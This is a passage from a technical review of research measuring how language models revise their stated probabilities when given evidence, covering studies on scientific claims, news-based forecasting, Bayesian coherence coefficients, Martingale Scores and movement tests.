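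Such results depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4o gave up only 8.3 percent of its right answers in the study above, but it switched 83.8 percent of the time when Kumaran and colleagues showed it both its own answer and an opposing adviser's. Their questions were deliberately hard, and their figure covers wrong first answers as well as right ones. Their adviser also had a stated accuracy of up to 100 percent, while the user in the earlier study had no stated accuracy.

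## Graded evidence on scientific questions and news about future events

When an adviser's accuracy is stated, the likelihood ratio can be calculated from it. Models that read papers or news regularly face evidence without such a number, such as a lab result or a headline. They have to judge from its content how much it should count, and no formula gives the correct posterior. Researchers therefore use weaker standards. They can write two versions of a passage, one clearly more reliable than the other, and check that the model is more confident after reading the more reliable one. They can ask specialists to rank kinds of evidence, or collect thousands of claims with known answers and measure how often the claims are true when the model's confidence changes by a given amount. For future events, they can compare the model's change in confidence with that of a crowd of human forecasters.

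### Passages written to be more or less reliable

Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o follow the usual rules for the direction in which confidence should change, as well as the rule that strong evidence should raise confidence more than weak evidence. These rules specify which posterior should be higher, but not by how much.

The test of the last rule used science exam questions, for which a language model wrote pairs of passages that all contained the right answer. The stronger passage in each pair cited an authoritative source rather than an anonymous post, gave specific details rather than general statements, reported recent findings rather than older ones, or described a controlled experiment rather than an eyewitness account. Both models stated higher confidence after the stronger passage, but it did not always improve their accuracy or the match between their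 confidence and accuracy.

So these models responded to signs of reliability in the right direction, much as later models discounted hearsay, but they may not have responded by a sensible amount. On a settled textbook question, for example, the date of the experiment should hardly matter, so a model that becomes noticeably more confident because the findings are recent may be over-updating.

Confidence followed the other rules less well. It did rise after a passage that supported the right answer, from 0.925 to 0.986 for GPT-4o on the science questions. But when Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo faulty reasoning on school mathematics problems, its stated confidence also rose, from 0.740 to 0.931, while its accuracy fell from 7.8 to 2.3 percent. They measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, so the faulty reasoning probably led it to new wrong answers rather than making it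 surer of its old ones.

Two other results are harder to justify. In one condition, the researchers added negated versions of half the supporting passage's sentences, so that the text contradicted itself. GPT-3.5-turbo's average confidence on science questions was 0.945 with this passage and 0.943 with the clean one. When GPT-4o received a passage that belonged to a different question, its confidence fell from 0.925 to 0.861, although its accuracy fell only from 73 to 70 percent.

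### Sixteen experimental results, added one at a time

Setting a standard for how far a model should update requires many claims with known answers. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used 96,000 biological claims with direct test results in published datasets. A typical claim is that a certain drug raises a certain gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells. Others concern genes that cancer cells need to grow, or genetic variants linked to human traits. For each claim, the researchers hid the direct test result and gave the model up to 16 results from other experiments, such as tests of the same drug in different cells. They chose the claims so that the hidden results supported half of them.

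They took 256 claims from each of the three fields and asked for the probability that each claim was true, first with no evidence, then with one item, then two, and so on up to 16, using a fresh prompt each time. The update for each added item is the change in log odds from the previous prompt. They report it in decibans, a unit from Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, and three roughly double them.

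They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they ran with and without reasoning. They also trained three versions of the Qwen model on the task and called them Ibis0. Two write a probability in text, one of them after reasoning. The third is a classifier that computes the probability directly, without generating text.

On average, every model's confidence rose after supporting items, fell after refuting ones and moved little after inconclusive ones. (The genetic-variant data contain no refuting items.) Every model gave the correct verdict a higher probability after 16 items than after none, although for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the gain on the gene-dependency claims was within the margin of error. The total movement was modest. Sixteen items shifted Claude Opus 5 by an average of 1.39 decibans towards the truth, equivalent to a rise in confidence from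 0.50 to 0.58. Qwen3 without reasoning shifted by 4.37 decibans, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.73.

A small change in confidence may be the wrong response to inconclusive items. If a drug has no significant effect on a gene in one line of cells, that is some evidence that it has none in a related line, in which case the claim counts as unsupported. About 88 percent of the items in the drug data were inconclusive, so small errors on them would add up.

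### Whether the updates were the right size

Igoe and colleagues judged whether a model's updates were the right size by checking which claims turned out to be true. Among cases where the model started from about the same confidence, they compared those where an item of evidence raised its odds by ten decibans (a factor of ten) with those where an item barely changed them. If the updates are the right size, the odds that the claim is true should be ten times as high in the first group. They repeated this for five bands of update size and fitted a slope, which is 1 for a model that updates correctly and less than 1 for one that over-updates.

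Every model's slope was below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 without reasoning. At that slope, a model that raises its confidence from 0.50 to 0.91 should have raised it only to 0.57. The highest was 0.89, for the version of Ibis0 that answers without reasoning, which was the only model whose margin of error included 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were in between.

The low slopes exaggerate over-updating in the models that write their answers, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. Each written probability was a single random sample, so the measured updates are noisy, which flattens the slope. If noise made up half the variance in its measured updates, even a model with perfect judgment would have a slope of only about 0.5. The classifier always gives the same number for the same prompt, so this noise can't affect its slope, which was 0.41. That is the study's cleanest evidence of over-updating,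 but it comes from a specially trained system, not one people would converse with.

The slope also excludes every item that did not change the model's number, which was 68 percent of items for the best-scoring Ibis0 model. That model's slope of 0.89 therefore means that when it changed its number, it did so by about the right amount. It may still have ignored some items it should have used.

The classifier also made the most accurate forecasts of any model. This doesn't imply that its updates were well sized, because accuracy depends on a forecaster's knowledge of the subject and its prior as well as on its updates. For the same reason, a poor score doesn't imply badly sized updates. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had Brier scores (the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome) of 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 that someone would score by always answering 50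 percent. Most of the error came from probabilities that were too low overall. A low prior would be sensible here, because fewer than one measurement in ten is positive in the original drug and gene-dependency data, and a model has no reason to expect that the experimenters selected the claims so that half are true. The slope avoids this problem because it compares cases with the same starting confidence.

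### Agreement with experts about which evidence matters

Bioinformaticians with doctorates had ranked the kinds of evidence in each field by relevance. For the drug claims, they ranked the same drug in another cell line as most relevant, followed by a drug with the same mechanism, a different drug in the same cells, a summary of the drug's effects across all genes, and finally an unrelated control.

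Igoe and colleagues correlated the experts' ranking with the size of each model's updates. The Ibis0 model without reasoning agreed best with the experts, with rank correlations of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.18 in the three fields. The classifier's correlations were only 0.09, 0.19 and 0.09. Judged by the experts' ranking, all the models gave too little weight to drugs that share a mechanism with the one in the claim. Claude Opus 5 relied heavily on the genome-wide summaries. On the genetic claims, the experts ranked evidence about other variants in the same gene linked to the same trait highest, but every model updated more on evidence about other traits linked to the same variant.

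The researchers concede that the ranking may be wrong when every model departs from it in the same way. Even a perfect updater would not score near 1 on this measure, because the experts ranked kinds of experiment and the likelihood ratio also depends on the result. An inconclusive result from the most relevant experiment can be weaker evidence than a dramatic result from a less relevant one, and most of the results were inconclusive.

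A model that can recognize strong evidence should also be able to pick the most informative experiment before seeing any results. Prompted models' choices removed at most 0.062 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. A procedure that simulated each experiment's possible outcomes and calculated how far each outcome would change the classifier's confidence removed 0.155 bits. However, the researchers measured the reduction by the classifier's own confidence, which the procedure was built to change. The procedure did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 when judged by how quickly confidence in the truth grew.

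### The order of the evidence, and evidence that conflicts

The same results should lead to the same confidence regardless of the order in which they are presented. To test this, Igoe and colleagues placed one compelling item first, fourth, seventh or last among nine neutral ones. The middle column of the table shows how much higher the final log odds were when the item came first than when it came later.

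They also tested whether the updates from separate pieces of evidence add up. They took a supporting result, made a refuting copy by reversing the direction of the effect, and presented each alone and then both together. The last column shows how much the update for the pair differed from the sum of the two separate updates.

| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | Departure from the sum (decibans) |
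|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The order effects are small. Even the classifier's order effect would only move a confidence of 0.50 to 0.56, and the test could detect none in GPT-5.6 Sol. By contrast, Llama2-7B's answers depended heavily on which of two conflicting passages came first. Reasoning shifted the effect by about half a deciban away from the first position in both the original Qwen model and the trained one.

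The failures to add up are much larger in some models. An error of 7.54 decibans multiplies or divides the odds by 5.7, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.85. (For Claude Opus 5, the paper's summary of this test gives 0.55, but its detailed analysis gives 1.55, with a margin of error from 1.27 to 1.85.) Some of this may be rational. Log odds add up exactly only when the two results are independent given whether the claim is true, and here the model saw two reports that were identical except for their opposite outcomes. A sensible reader might suspect a mistake in one of them and trust both less. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to the pair almost exactly matched the sum of its responses to each report, so the task didn't force Qwen3 to respond as it did without reasoning.

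Results can also depend on when a researcher asks for the model's confidence. Work presented at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, found that asking after every item and asking only at the end produce opposite positional biases. The biology study obtained each number by asking a single question at the end of a fresh prompt. Its reassuring results on order may therefore not hold in a conversation where a user requests a new estimate after each piece of news.

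### News and the movement of a forecasting crowd

Even the outcome of an event is a poor standard for judging a single update to a forecast. Someone who raises their estimate of the chance of a treaty from 5 to 8 percent after an encouraging speech may have judged the speech correctly, whether or not the treaty is signed. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) instead uses as its standard the human forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects people's probabilities for future events and publishes a running community forecast.

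Yuan and colleagues built 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news item. They took a new comment under a question as a sign that something might have happened, then searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. The model estimated the probability in two separate prompts, first as of the day the question opened, and then as of the day of the news item, with the item included. They compared the change in the model's estimate with the change in the community forecast between the same dates.

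They tested six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason, and the others were their ordinary counterparts. When the models stated their confidence on a ten-point scale, the direction of change (up, down or none) matched the crowd's in 22 to 35 percent of cases, about what guessing among three options would achieve. Asking the models directly whether the news should raise, lower or not affect the forecast worked better. The 8-billion-parameter reasoning model then agreed with the crowd 49 percent of the time, up from 34. It seems to have had some idea of how the news should change the forecast that its two numerical estimates didn't reflect.

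Giving the two larger reasoning models every news item since the question opened, instead of only the latest one, reduced their agreement with the crowd by about 3 percentage points. Telling them the crowd's current forecast did not measurably increase that agreement.

Yuan and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that the models moved too little. They report the average squared difference between each model's change and the crowd's, which was 0.023 to 0.027, so the typical gap was about 15 or 16 percentage points. If the crowd moves up by 10 points, a model that doesn't move and a model that moves up by 20 have the same squared difference. All six models were also further from the crowd after the news than before it, but this could happen because a model moved too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

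Several features of the design make the size of these updates hard to judge at all:

- **The scale was coarse.** With ten steps, the smallest possible change is about 10 percentage points. A model can't follow a crowd that goes from 60 to 65 percent.
- **The crowd knew more.** Its change covers everything that happened since the question opened, but in the main test the model saw a single news item. A model that weighed that item correctly would often move less than the crowd.
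- **The two numbers were on different scales.** The researchers rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that leaves 50 percent at 0.50 but turns 100 percent into 0.73, and they describe no matching step for the models. A crowd that went from 60 to 90 percent would count as moving by about 13 points.

The second point makes models seem to update too little, and the third can make them seem to update too much. The study is good evidence that small models were bad at following the news, but it doesn't establish whether they under-updated.

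### Letting Bayes' rule do the arithmetic

A natural remedy is to have the model judge each item of evidence, after which the new probability is calculated with a formula. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared this with letting the model write down a new probability itself. His forecasting system searches the web for up to ten steps. At each step, the model revises a short record of its current probability, the main evidence for and against, and the open questions.

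In the Bayesian alternative, the model never states a probability. For each search result, it rates from 0 to 10 how typical the result would be if the event were going to happen, and in a separate call how typical it would be if the event were not. If these ratings are r₁ and r₀, the result contributes

λ = ln [(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)]

and the final confidence follows from

final log odds = prior log odds + α × (sum of all λ)

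Ratings of 7 and 4 give a λ of 0.51. An α below 1 corrects for double counting when search results overlap. With an α of 0.35, these ratings would raise a confidence of 0.50 to about 0.54.

On 80 questions, the free-text method did clearly better than the Bayesian versions. Murphy's results, converted to Brier scores, are 0.136 for the prior alone, 0.117 for the best of eight Bayesian versions and 0.088 for the free-text forecasts. The Bayesian versions did worse despite having an advantage, because Murphy chose the best α for each on the same 80 questions.

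The chosen values of α ranged from 0.35 down to 0, so in one version the forecasts were most accurate when the evidence was given no weight. When each search result was rated without regard to earlier ones, the best value was 0.05. Overlap between results presumably explains part of why the values were so low, and poor ratings explain the rest. Murphy also tried asking the model directly for the log of the likelihood ratio, and got exaggerated numbers that often had the wrong sign.

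This matters for tests that take the likelihood ratio from the model itself, as Imran and colleagues and Atwell and colleagues do. When a model's update disagrees with its own likelihoods, the likelihoods may be less reliable than the update, as they were in Murphy's experiment. However, his typicality ratings are only a rough substitute for true likelihoods, and other ways of asking might work better.

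The free-text forecasts could be erratic too. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the system started at 0.50 and dropped to 0.05 after a first search, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 0.65 when it found that the US president had signed an order and that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there through seven inconclusive steps, then submitted a forecast of 0.28. That last drop came not from a new search result but from combining two things the model had already seen, both of which suggested that the site's maps were fixed images that somebody would have to redraw by hand. WorldAtlas didn't make the change, so this forecast was the best of five runs. An analysis that attributes each change in confidence to the latest item, as the biology study does, could not explain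 an update like this one.

### How people respond to weak and strong signals

Comparing models with people helps show whether the way models update is unusual. For decades, laboratory experiments found that people change their confidence too little when given new evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noted that this conclusion rested on a narrow range of evidence. A survey of the field listed more than 500 experimental conditions of the standard kind, and none used a signal with an accuracy below 60 percent.

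In one experiment, 500 people worked on a simple problem with 16 different strengths of evidence. Two states were equally likely, and participants saw one signal that was right with a stated probability p, so the correct posterior was p. When p was two thirds or more, people changed their confidence too little, as in the older experiments. When p was below 60 percent, they changed it too much, and they treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. The switch from too much to too little came at about 64 percent.

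A short formula describes their answers. If S is the log odds of the signal's accuracy, people behaved as if it were

perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76

Someone who follows this formula answers 56 percent after a signal that is right 55 percent of the time, and 83 percent after one that is right 90 percent of the time. Augenblick and colleagues argue that people who are unsure how strong a signal is lean towards a middling estimate, and so overrate weak signals and underrate strong ones. Two findings support this explanation: people whose judgments of strength varied more made larger errors in both directions, and practice reduced both errors. Participants also gave too little weight to the number of signals, which agrees with Griffin and Tversky's earlier finding about sample size.

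The pattern appears outside the laboratory as well, although nobody knows the true strength of each piece of news there. The researchers got round this with a consequence of conservation of expected evidence. With p₀ as the prior and p₁ as the posterior, it is

average of (p₁ − p₀)² = p₀(1 − p₀) − average of p₁(1 − p₁)

The left side is how much confidence moves, and the right side is how much uncertainty falls. In the bearing example, uncertainty falls by 0.084, from 0.24 to an average of 0.156, and the average squared movement is also 0.084. Someone whose confidence moves more than this on average is over-updating.

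Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting exchange and to 5,500 trading days of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much long before the outcome, when a day's news reveals little about it, and too little close to the end, when news is highly informative.

The WorldAtlas forecast is an example of excessive movement. The squares of its three changes add up to 0.70, while a Bayesian who starts at 0.50 can expect a total of at most 0.25, even by the time the answer is certain. One run isn't enough to show that a model moves too much, but anyone with a few hundred such runs could carry out the test without waiting for the outcomes.

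None of the model studies discussed so far shows the whole human pattern of over-updating on weak evidence and under-updating on strong evidence. The biology study comes closest to showing the first part, since most of its items carried little information and every model over-updated, as people probably would have. But it has too few strong items to show whether the models would under-update on those.

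The experiment with the fictitious adviser suggests that Gemma 3 12B, like people, exaggerates evidence less as the evidence gets stronger. With its own answer hidden, the model exaggerated the advice of a 60 percent accurate adviser by a factor of about 6 in log odds, and that of a 70 percent accurate one by about 3.8. For people, the formula gives 1.1 and 0.9, so at 70 percent the model still over-updates heavily while people already under-update slightly. These results come from one small 2025 model that answered by picking a letter. Researchers once believed that people simply under-update because they had tested them only on strong signals, and a study that gives models evidence of only one strength could go wrong in the same way.

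## Coherence tests that need no right answer

Coherence tests check only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, so researchers can apply them immediately to any subject, even forecasts about 2028. The studies of scientific claims and news instead compared models with an outside reference, such as a hidden test result or a crowd of forecasters.

### Four probabilities that have to fit together

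The most direct test of conservation of expected evidence is to ask the model for four probabilities in separate prompts: P(H), P(E), P(H given E) and P(H given not-E). The average of the last two, weighted by the model's probabilities for E and not-E, should equal P(H).

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the bearing being cracked and 0.56 to an alarm. Its probability of a crack would rise to 0.857 after an alarm and fall to 0.5 after no alarm. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, its average posterior is 0.70. A coherent model's average posterior would equal its prior of 0.6, so these probabilities are inconsistent whether or not the bearing is cracked.

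In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) made this one of ten checks on models that forecast events. They extended a 2023 proposal by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr to judge models by their logical consistency when nobody can judge their correctness. They took questions from forecasting websites and news articles, paired related ones, and had a language model write the combined and conditional versions.

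A mismatch is scored by treating the model's probabilities as prices at which it must trade. If the prices are inconsistent, a trader can choose bets that make money however events turn out, as in van Fraassen's Dutch book. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, and a case fails at 0.01 or more. Giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6 is just enough to fail.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the expected-evidence check in 47 percent of the cases from forecasting websites and 45 percent of those from news articles. These failures don't show that it handled evidence badly, because it also failed a simpler check, giving the same probability to two wordings of one question, in 56 and 53 percent of cases. A model whose probabilities vary that much with the wording will often fail a test that combines four probabilities, even if it weighs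 evidence perfectly. Asking each question several times would show how many of the failures were due to noise.

The check also uses only hypothetical evidence. The model estimates how likely H would be if E happened, but nobody tells it that E has happened. It could give a sensible estimate and still react unreasonably to an actual report of E.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can pass this check, along with those on rewording and negation, without knowing anything, by always answering 50 percent. They also built a system that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and adjusts the model's forecasts to make them consistent with one another. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks that the system used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

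A more serious limitation for measuring updates is that the check tests whether they balance, not whether they are the right size. Suppose the model would move from 0.6 to only 0.70 after an alarm, and to 0.473 after silence. The average is 0.56 × 0.70 + 0.44 × 0.473 = 0.6, so the model passes, although both updates cover only about a third of the required distance in log odds. To catch this error, the researcher also has to ask the model how probable an alarm is if the bearing has cracked. If the model answers 0.8, its answers give two different probabilities for a crack and an alarm together, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.56 × 0.70 = 0.39.

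A check of this kind, on conditional probabilities, was also a better guide to accuracy than the expected-evidence check. Paleka and colleagues correlated models' inconsistency with their Brier scores (lower is better). With the profit-based score, the correlation for the conditional-probability check was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news. For the expected-evidence check, it was 0.20 and −0.11. With a second scoring method, the expected-evidence correlations were 0.77 and 0.06. The study covered only a few models, and part of any such correlation arises because better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent.

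### Comparing updates with the model's own likelihoods

Imran and colleagues also ask for the likelihoods. Their main measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between expected and observed updates across many cases. For two rival answers, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence x, these updates are

expected update = ln [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]

observed update = ln [P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

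In one literature example, the rival answers complete the sentence "My favourite author is" with William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the speaker's remark that they prefer reading social observers. If a model assigns that remark three times as much probability when the favourite author is Austen as when it is Shakespeare, its log odds for Austen over Shakespeare should rise by ln 3, or about 1.10, after the remark.

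GPT-4o wrote the material for ten categories like this one, each with at least five possible answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening passages. Combining every pair of answers with every piece of evidence and every opening passage gave 6,460 cases. The cases overlap heavily, since five answers make ten pairs, so they contain less information than 6,460 independent cases would.

All the models were base models, with no instruction tuning. The table gives the smallest and largest models that Imran and colleagues list in each family. The slope is the average change in the observed update per unit of expected update. The relative spread is the slope divided by the correlation, and measures how widely the observed updates varied compared with the expected ones.

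| Model (billions of parameters) | Correlation | Slope | Relative spread | Same direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.14) | 0.477 | 0.351 | 0.74 | 64.4 |
| GPT-2 (1.61) | 0.595 | 0.329 | 0.55 | 67.9 |
| Pythia (0.21) | 0.505 | 0.340 | 0.67 | 63.7 |
| Pythia (12.00) | 0.681 | 0.396 | 0.58 | 73.7 |
| Falcon 3 (1.67) | 0.594 | 0.295 | 0.50 | 70.4 |
| Falcon 3 (10.31) | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.51 | 74.3 |
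| Llama 3 (1.24) | 0.658 | 0.381 | 0.58 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3 (8.03) | 0.739 | 0.457 | 0.62 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3.09) | 0.667 | 0.390 | 0.58 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14.77) | 0.743 | 0.482 | 0.65 | 75.8 |

Larger models had higher coefficients, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of model size across all the models tested. This result conflicts with the 2023 study by Fluri and colleagues, which found no improvement in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier study's score, which measured the size of errors, penalized the stronger model for giving more extreme probabilities.

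But a model can have a high coefficient and still make updates of the wrong size. The larger GPT-2 model has a higher correlation than the smaller one but a lower slope, which means its updates are smaller relative to what its own likelihoods require. Even the best slope in the table, 0.482, is far below the 1 required by Bayes' rule. At that slope, the remark about social observers would on average raise a model's confidence in Austen over Shakespeare from 0.50 to 0.63 instead of 0.75.

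Random error in the expected updates would flatten the slope, as it did in the biology study, but it probably doesn't account for the whole shortfall. If all the scatter around the line came from such error, the corrected slope would be the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation. That gives 0.84 for the larger Llama model and between 0.74 and 0.93 for eight of the ten models. Only the two smallest models would have corrected slopes above 1. So these base models still fall short of their own expected updates, though by less than the raw slopes suggest.

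This correction doesn't account for likelihood ratios that are systematically exaggerated. The likelihood of an evidence sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so many small preferences about wording can combine into a large ratio that has little to do with the claim. Consistent with this, the slopes were lower when the model assigned lower probabilities to the evidence sentences.

### Updating over a long game

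Games with known rules avoid this problem because the researcher can calculate the likelihoods. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) applied the coefficient round by round to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, each player repeatedly chooses action A or B, and the model has to work out which of two types of opponent it faces. If one type plays A 80 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, each A should add ln 2, or about 0.69, to the log odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15.

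They measured confidence both by asking the model and by using a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict the opponent's type from the network's activations. In the early rounds, updates measured with the probe matched Bayes' rule much better than stated updates did. By round 10, however, the probe's coefficient had fallen to less than half its starting value. In a poker game and a game of hidden identities, it had fallen that far by the third turn. The coefficient for stated confidence also declined.

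In the simplest game, Llama 3.1 70B's slope began at about 1 and then fell below it. Its early updates were therefore about the right size, unlike those of the smaller base models above, and it under-updated only later in the game. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the opponent's first and latest actions were easier to recover from the activations than those in between, so the model may under-update partly because it retains the middle rounds less well.

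The measurement may account for some of the decline. After many rounds, the correct confidence is often close to 0 or 1, where a tiny error in probability becomes a large error in log odds. Random errors of this kind would lower the correlation but not the slope. A probe that rarely gives extreme probabilities could lower both, because the measured confidence would have little room to rise, however strong the next piece of evidence was.

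### Predicting the update from the prior

Often there are no likelihoods to work with. When a model reasons its way through a question in text, for example, its confidence may change at every step without any new evidence arriving. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, proposed a test that needs only the confidence before and after each step. By conservation of expected evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update from the prior. They therefore fit a straight line across many questions:

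p₁ − p₀ = a + M × p₀ + error

Here p₀ is the prior, p₁ is the posterior, a is a constant and M is the Martingale Score. A positive score means that claims with high priors tend to rise relative to claims with low ones, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the gap between a claim that starts at 0.8 and one that starts at 0.2 widens by 6 percentage points on average. A negative score means that confidence tends to move back towards the middle.

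They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on three kinds of question:

- forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket;
- opinions from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite arguments against their own views;
- decisions to accept or reject papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, based on the abstracts and reviews.

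Each model worked under three conditions: no special instruction, an instruction to think critically, and an instruction to argue only for its existing view. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions.

These scores measure a single step, and their effects can compound. If nothing else moves the model's confidence and the average prior is 0.5, five steps with a score of 0.103 would raise a confidence of 0.6 to about 0.66. With the forecasting average, it would reach only 0.62.

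The pattern was weaker when two copies of a model debated the question. On forecasts, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

He and colleagues also report a link between the score and accuracy. Across the settings in which models reasoned step by step about forecasts, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the result of always answering 50 percent, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score slightly above 0.25. This is some evidence that the score detects a real fault, although they did not establish the same link for the paper decisions.

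### What a Martingale Score can mean

A model can get a perfect score of zero without updating well. If it never changes its confidence, its update is zero whatever its prior, so it scores zero. A model that changes its confidence at random also scores zero if the changes are unrelated to the prior.

Noise in the measured prior pushes the score down. Suppose a confidence of 0.60 is misread as 0.65. The next reading will probably be closer to 0.60, so it looks as if a high prior led to a fall. A prior misread as too low produces an apparent rise in the same way. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out the size of this effect. For a perfectly rational agent, the measured score is not zero but

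−σ² / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true priors and σ² the variance of the errors. If true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and errors one of 0.05, the score is −0.038. That would be enough to cancel an effect as large as the forecasting average. Random noise of this kind can't explain why 51 scores were positive, and the true values may well be higher.

Underconfident first answers could explain them, however. Suppose a model first answers 0.4 and 0.6 when the information it already has justifies 0.3 and 0.7. If reasoning then moves its confidence to those values, the score is strongly positive. The model has broken the rule, but the error was in its first answers, and reasoning corrected it. The link with worse forecasts counts against this explanation, though He and colleagues also saw a small overall tendency for reasoning to bring confidence closer to the truth.

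The way confidence was measured makes a timid prior more plausible. GPT-4o, acting as judge, read the tested model's reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. It was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, starting with a probability that represented its view before any of the steps. The starting point was therefore GPT-4o's estimate, not the tested model's. If the judge starts only slightly above 50% for yes, and the tested model was highly confident of yes all along, each argument the model writes moves the judge further towards yes. The score is then positive even though the tested model's confidence never changed.

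He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of other judges. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.78 with three other models, and 0.72 and 0.88 with two people, who each rated about 20 problems. This agreement makes it less likely that the ratings reflect a quirk of GPT-4o, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the instructions, which were the same for all the judges.

The results with the one-sided instruction are also odd, because telling models to use only arguments for their existing belief should have produced by far the highest scores. The average was 0.082, compared with 0.075 without an instruction and 0.072 with the critical one, and the margins of error overlap. All three negative scores in step-by-step reasoning came from this instruction, on paper decisions. When He and colleagues allowed for differences between models and subjects in a further analysis, they did find a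 clear increase under this instruction.

The experiment added no outside evidence, as the paper acknowledges. The model could use only the original prompt and information already stored in its network. The score therefore describes how confidence changes as a model reasons, which may differ from how it changes when the model receives new evidence.

### How far confidence moves in total

The movement test of the economists Augenblick and Rabin also needs only a record of changing confidence. It compares the average squared movement with the average fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p). Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler applied this test to market prices. In the bearing example, both averages are 0.084.

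Some algebra shows what the test responds to. For any single step, the squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(p₁ − p₀)² − [p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)] = (1 − 2p₀) × (p₁ − p₀)

This excess is positive when confidence moves toward 0.5 and negative when it moves away. A Bayesian's excess is zero on average.

As a result, the test mostly catches over-updating when the confidence later reverses. Suppose a model treats the alarm and the silence as having likelihood ratios of 16 and 1/16, when the correct ratios are 4 and 1/4. Its confidence rises to 0.96 after the alarm or falls to 0.086 after the silence, and the average excess for this first step is only 0.005. When somebody then opens the machine and finds the truth, many of these extreme confidences turn out to be wrong, and the average excess for that step is 0.121.

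The formula also shows that the movement test is closely related to the Martingale Score. Both depend on the product of the update and the prior's distance from a midpoint, which is 0.5 for the movement test and the average prior for the Martingale Score. Positive excess movement and a negative Martingale Score are therefore the same finding if the average prior is 0.5, or if the model's confidences across a full list of options add up to 1. In either case, agreement between the two tests follows from arithmetic, so it isn't independent confirmation.

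Akke and colleagues used both tests on models that chose laboratory experiments. Their September 2026 study covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In one task, the model looked for the best of 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it picked five combinations and then received their measured results. Unlike the models in the reasoning study, these models received new evidence in every round.

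The researchers measured confidence by having GPT-5-mini read each model's reasoning and estimate the probability that each option, such as a particular ligand, belonged to the best combination. They derived a second estimate from the options the model chose to test. The two estimates correlated at 0.759 over 13,484 pieces of reasoning. The researchers left out one of the seven datasets, on metal catalysts, because its mixtures did not divide into separate options.

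Both estimates are noisy, and noise produces false signs of over-updating in both tests. It adds 2σ² to the average movement at every step, as well as pushing the Martingale Score down. Akke and colleagues correct the score by using the reading from one round earlier:

corrected M = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

Cov is covariance, and bₜ is the reading in round t. An error in the earlier reading doesn't affect the two later ones, so it no longer creates a false link between prior and update. For the movement test, the noise is estimated from successive changes, because an error that raises one reading makes confidence appear to rise and then fall.

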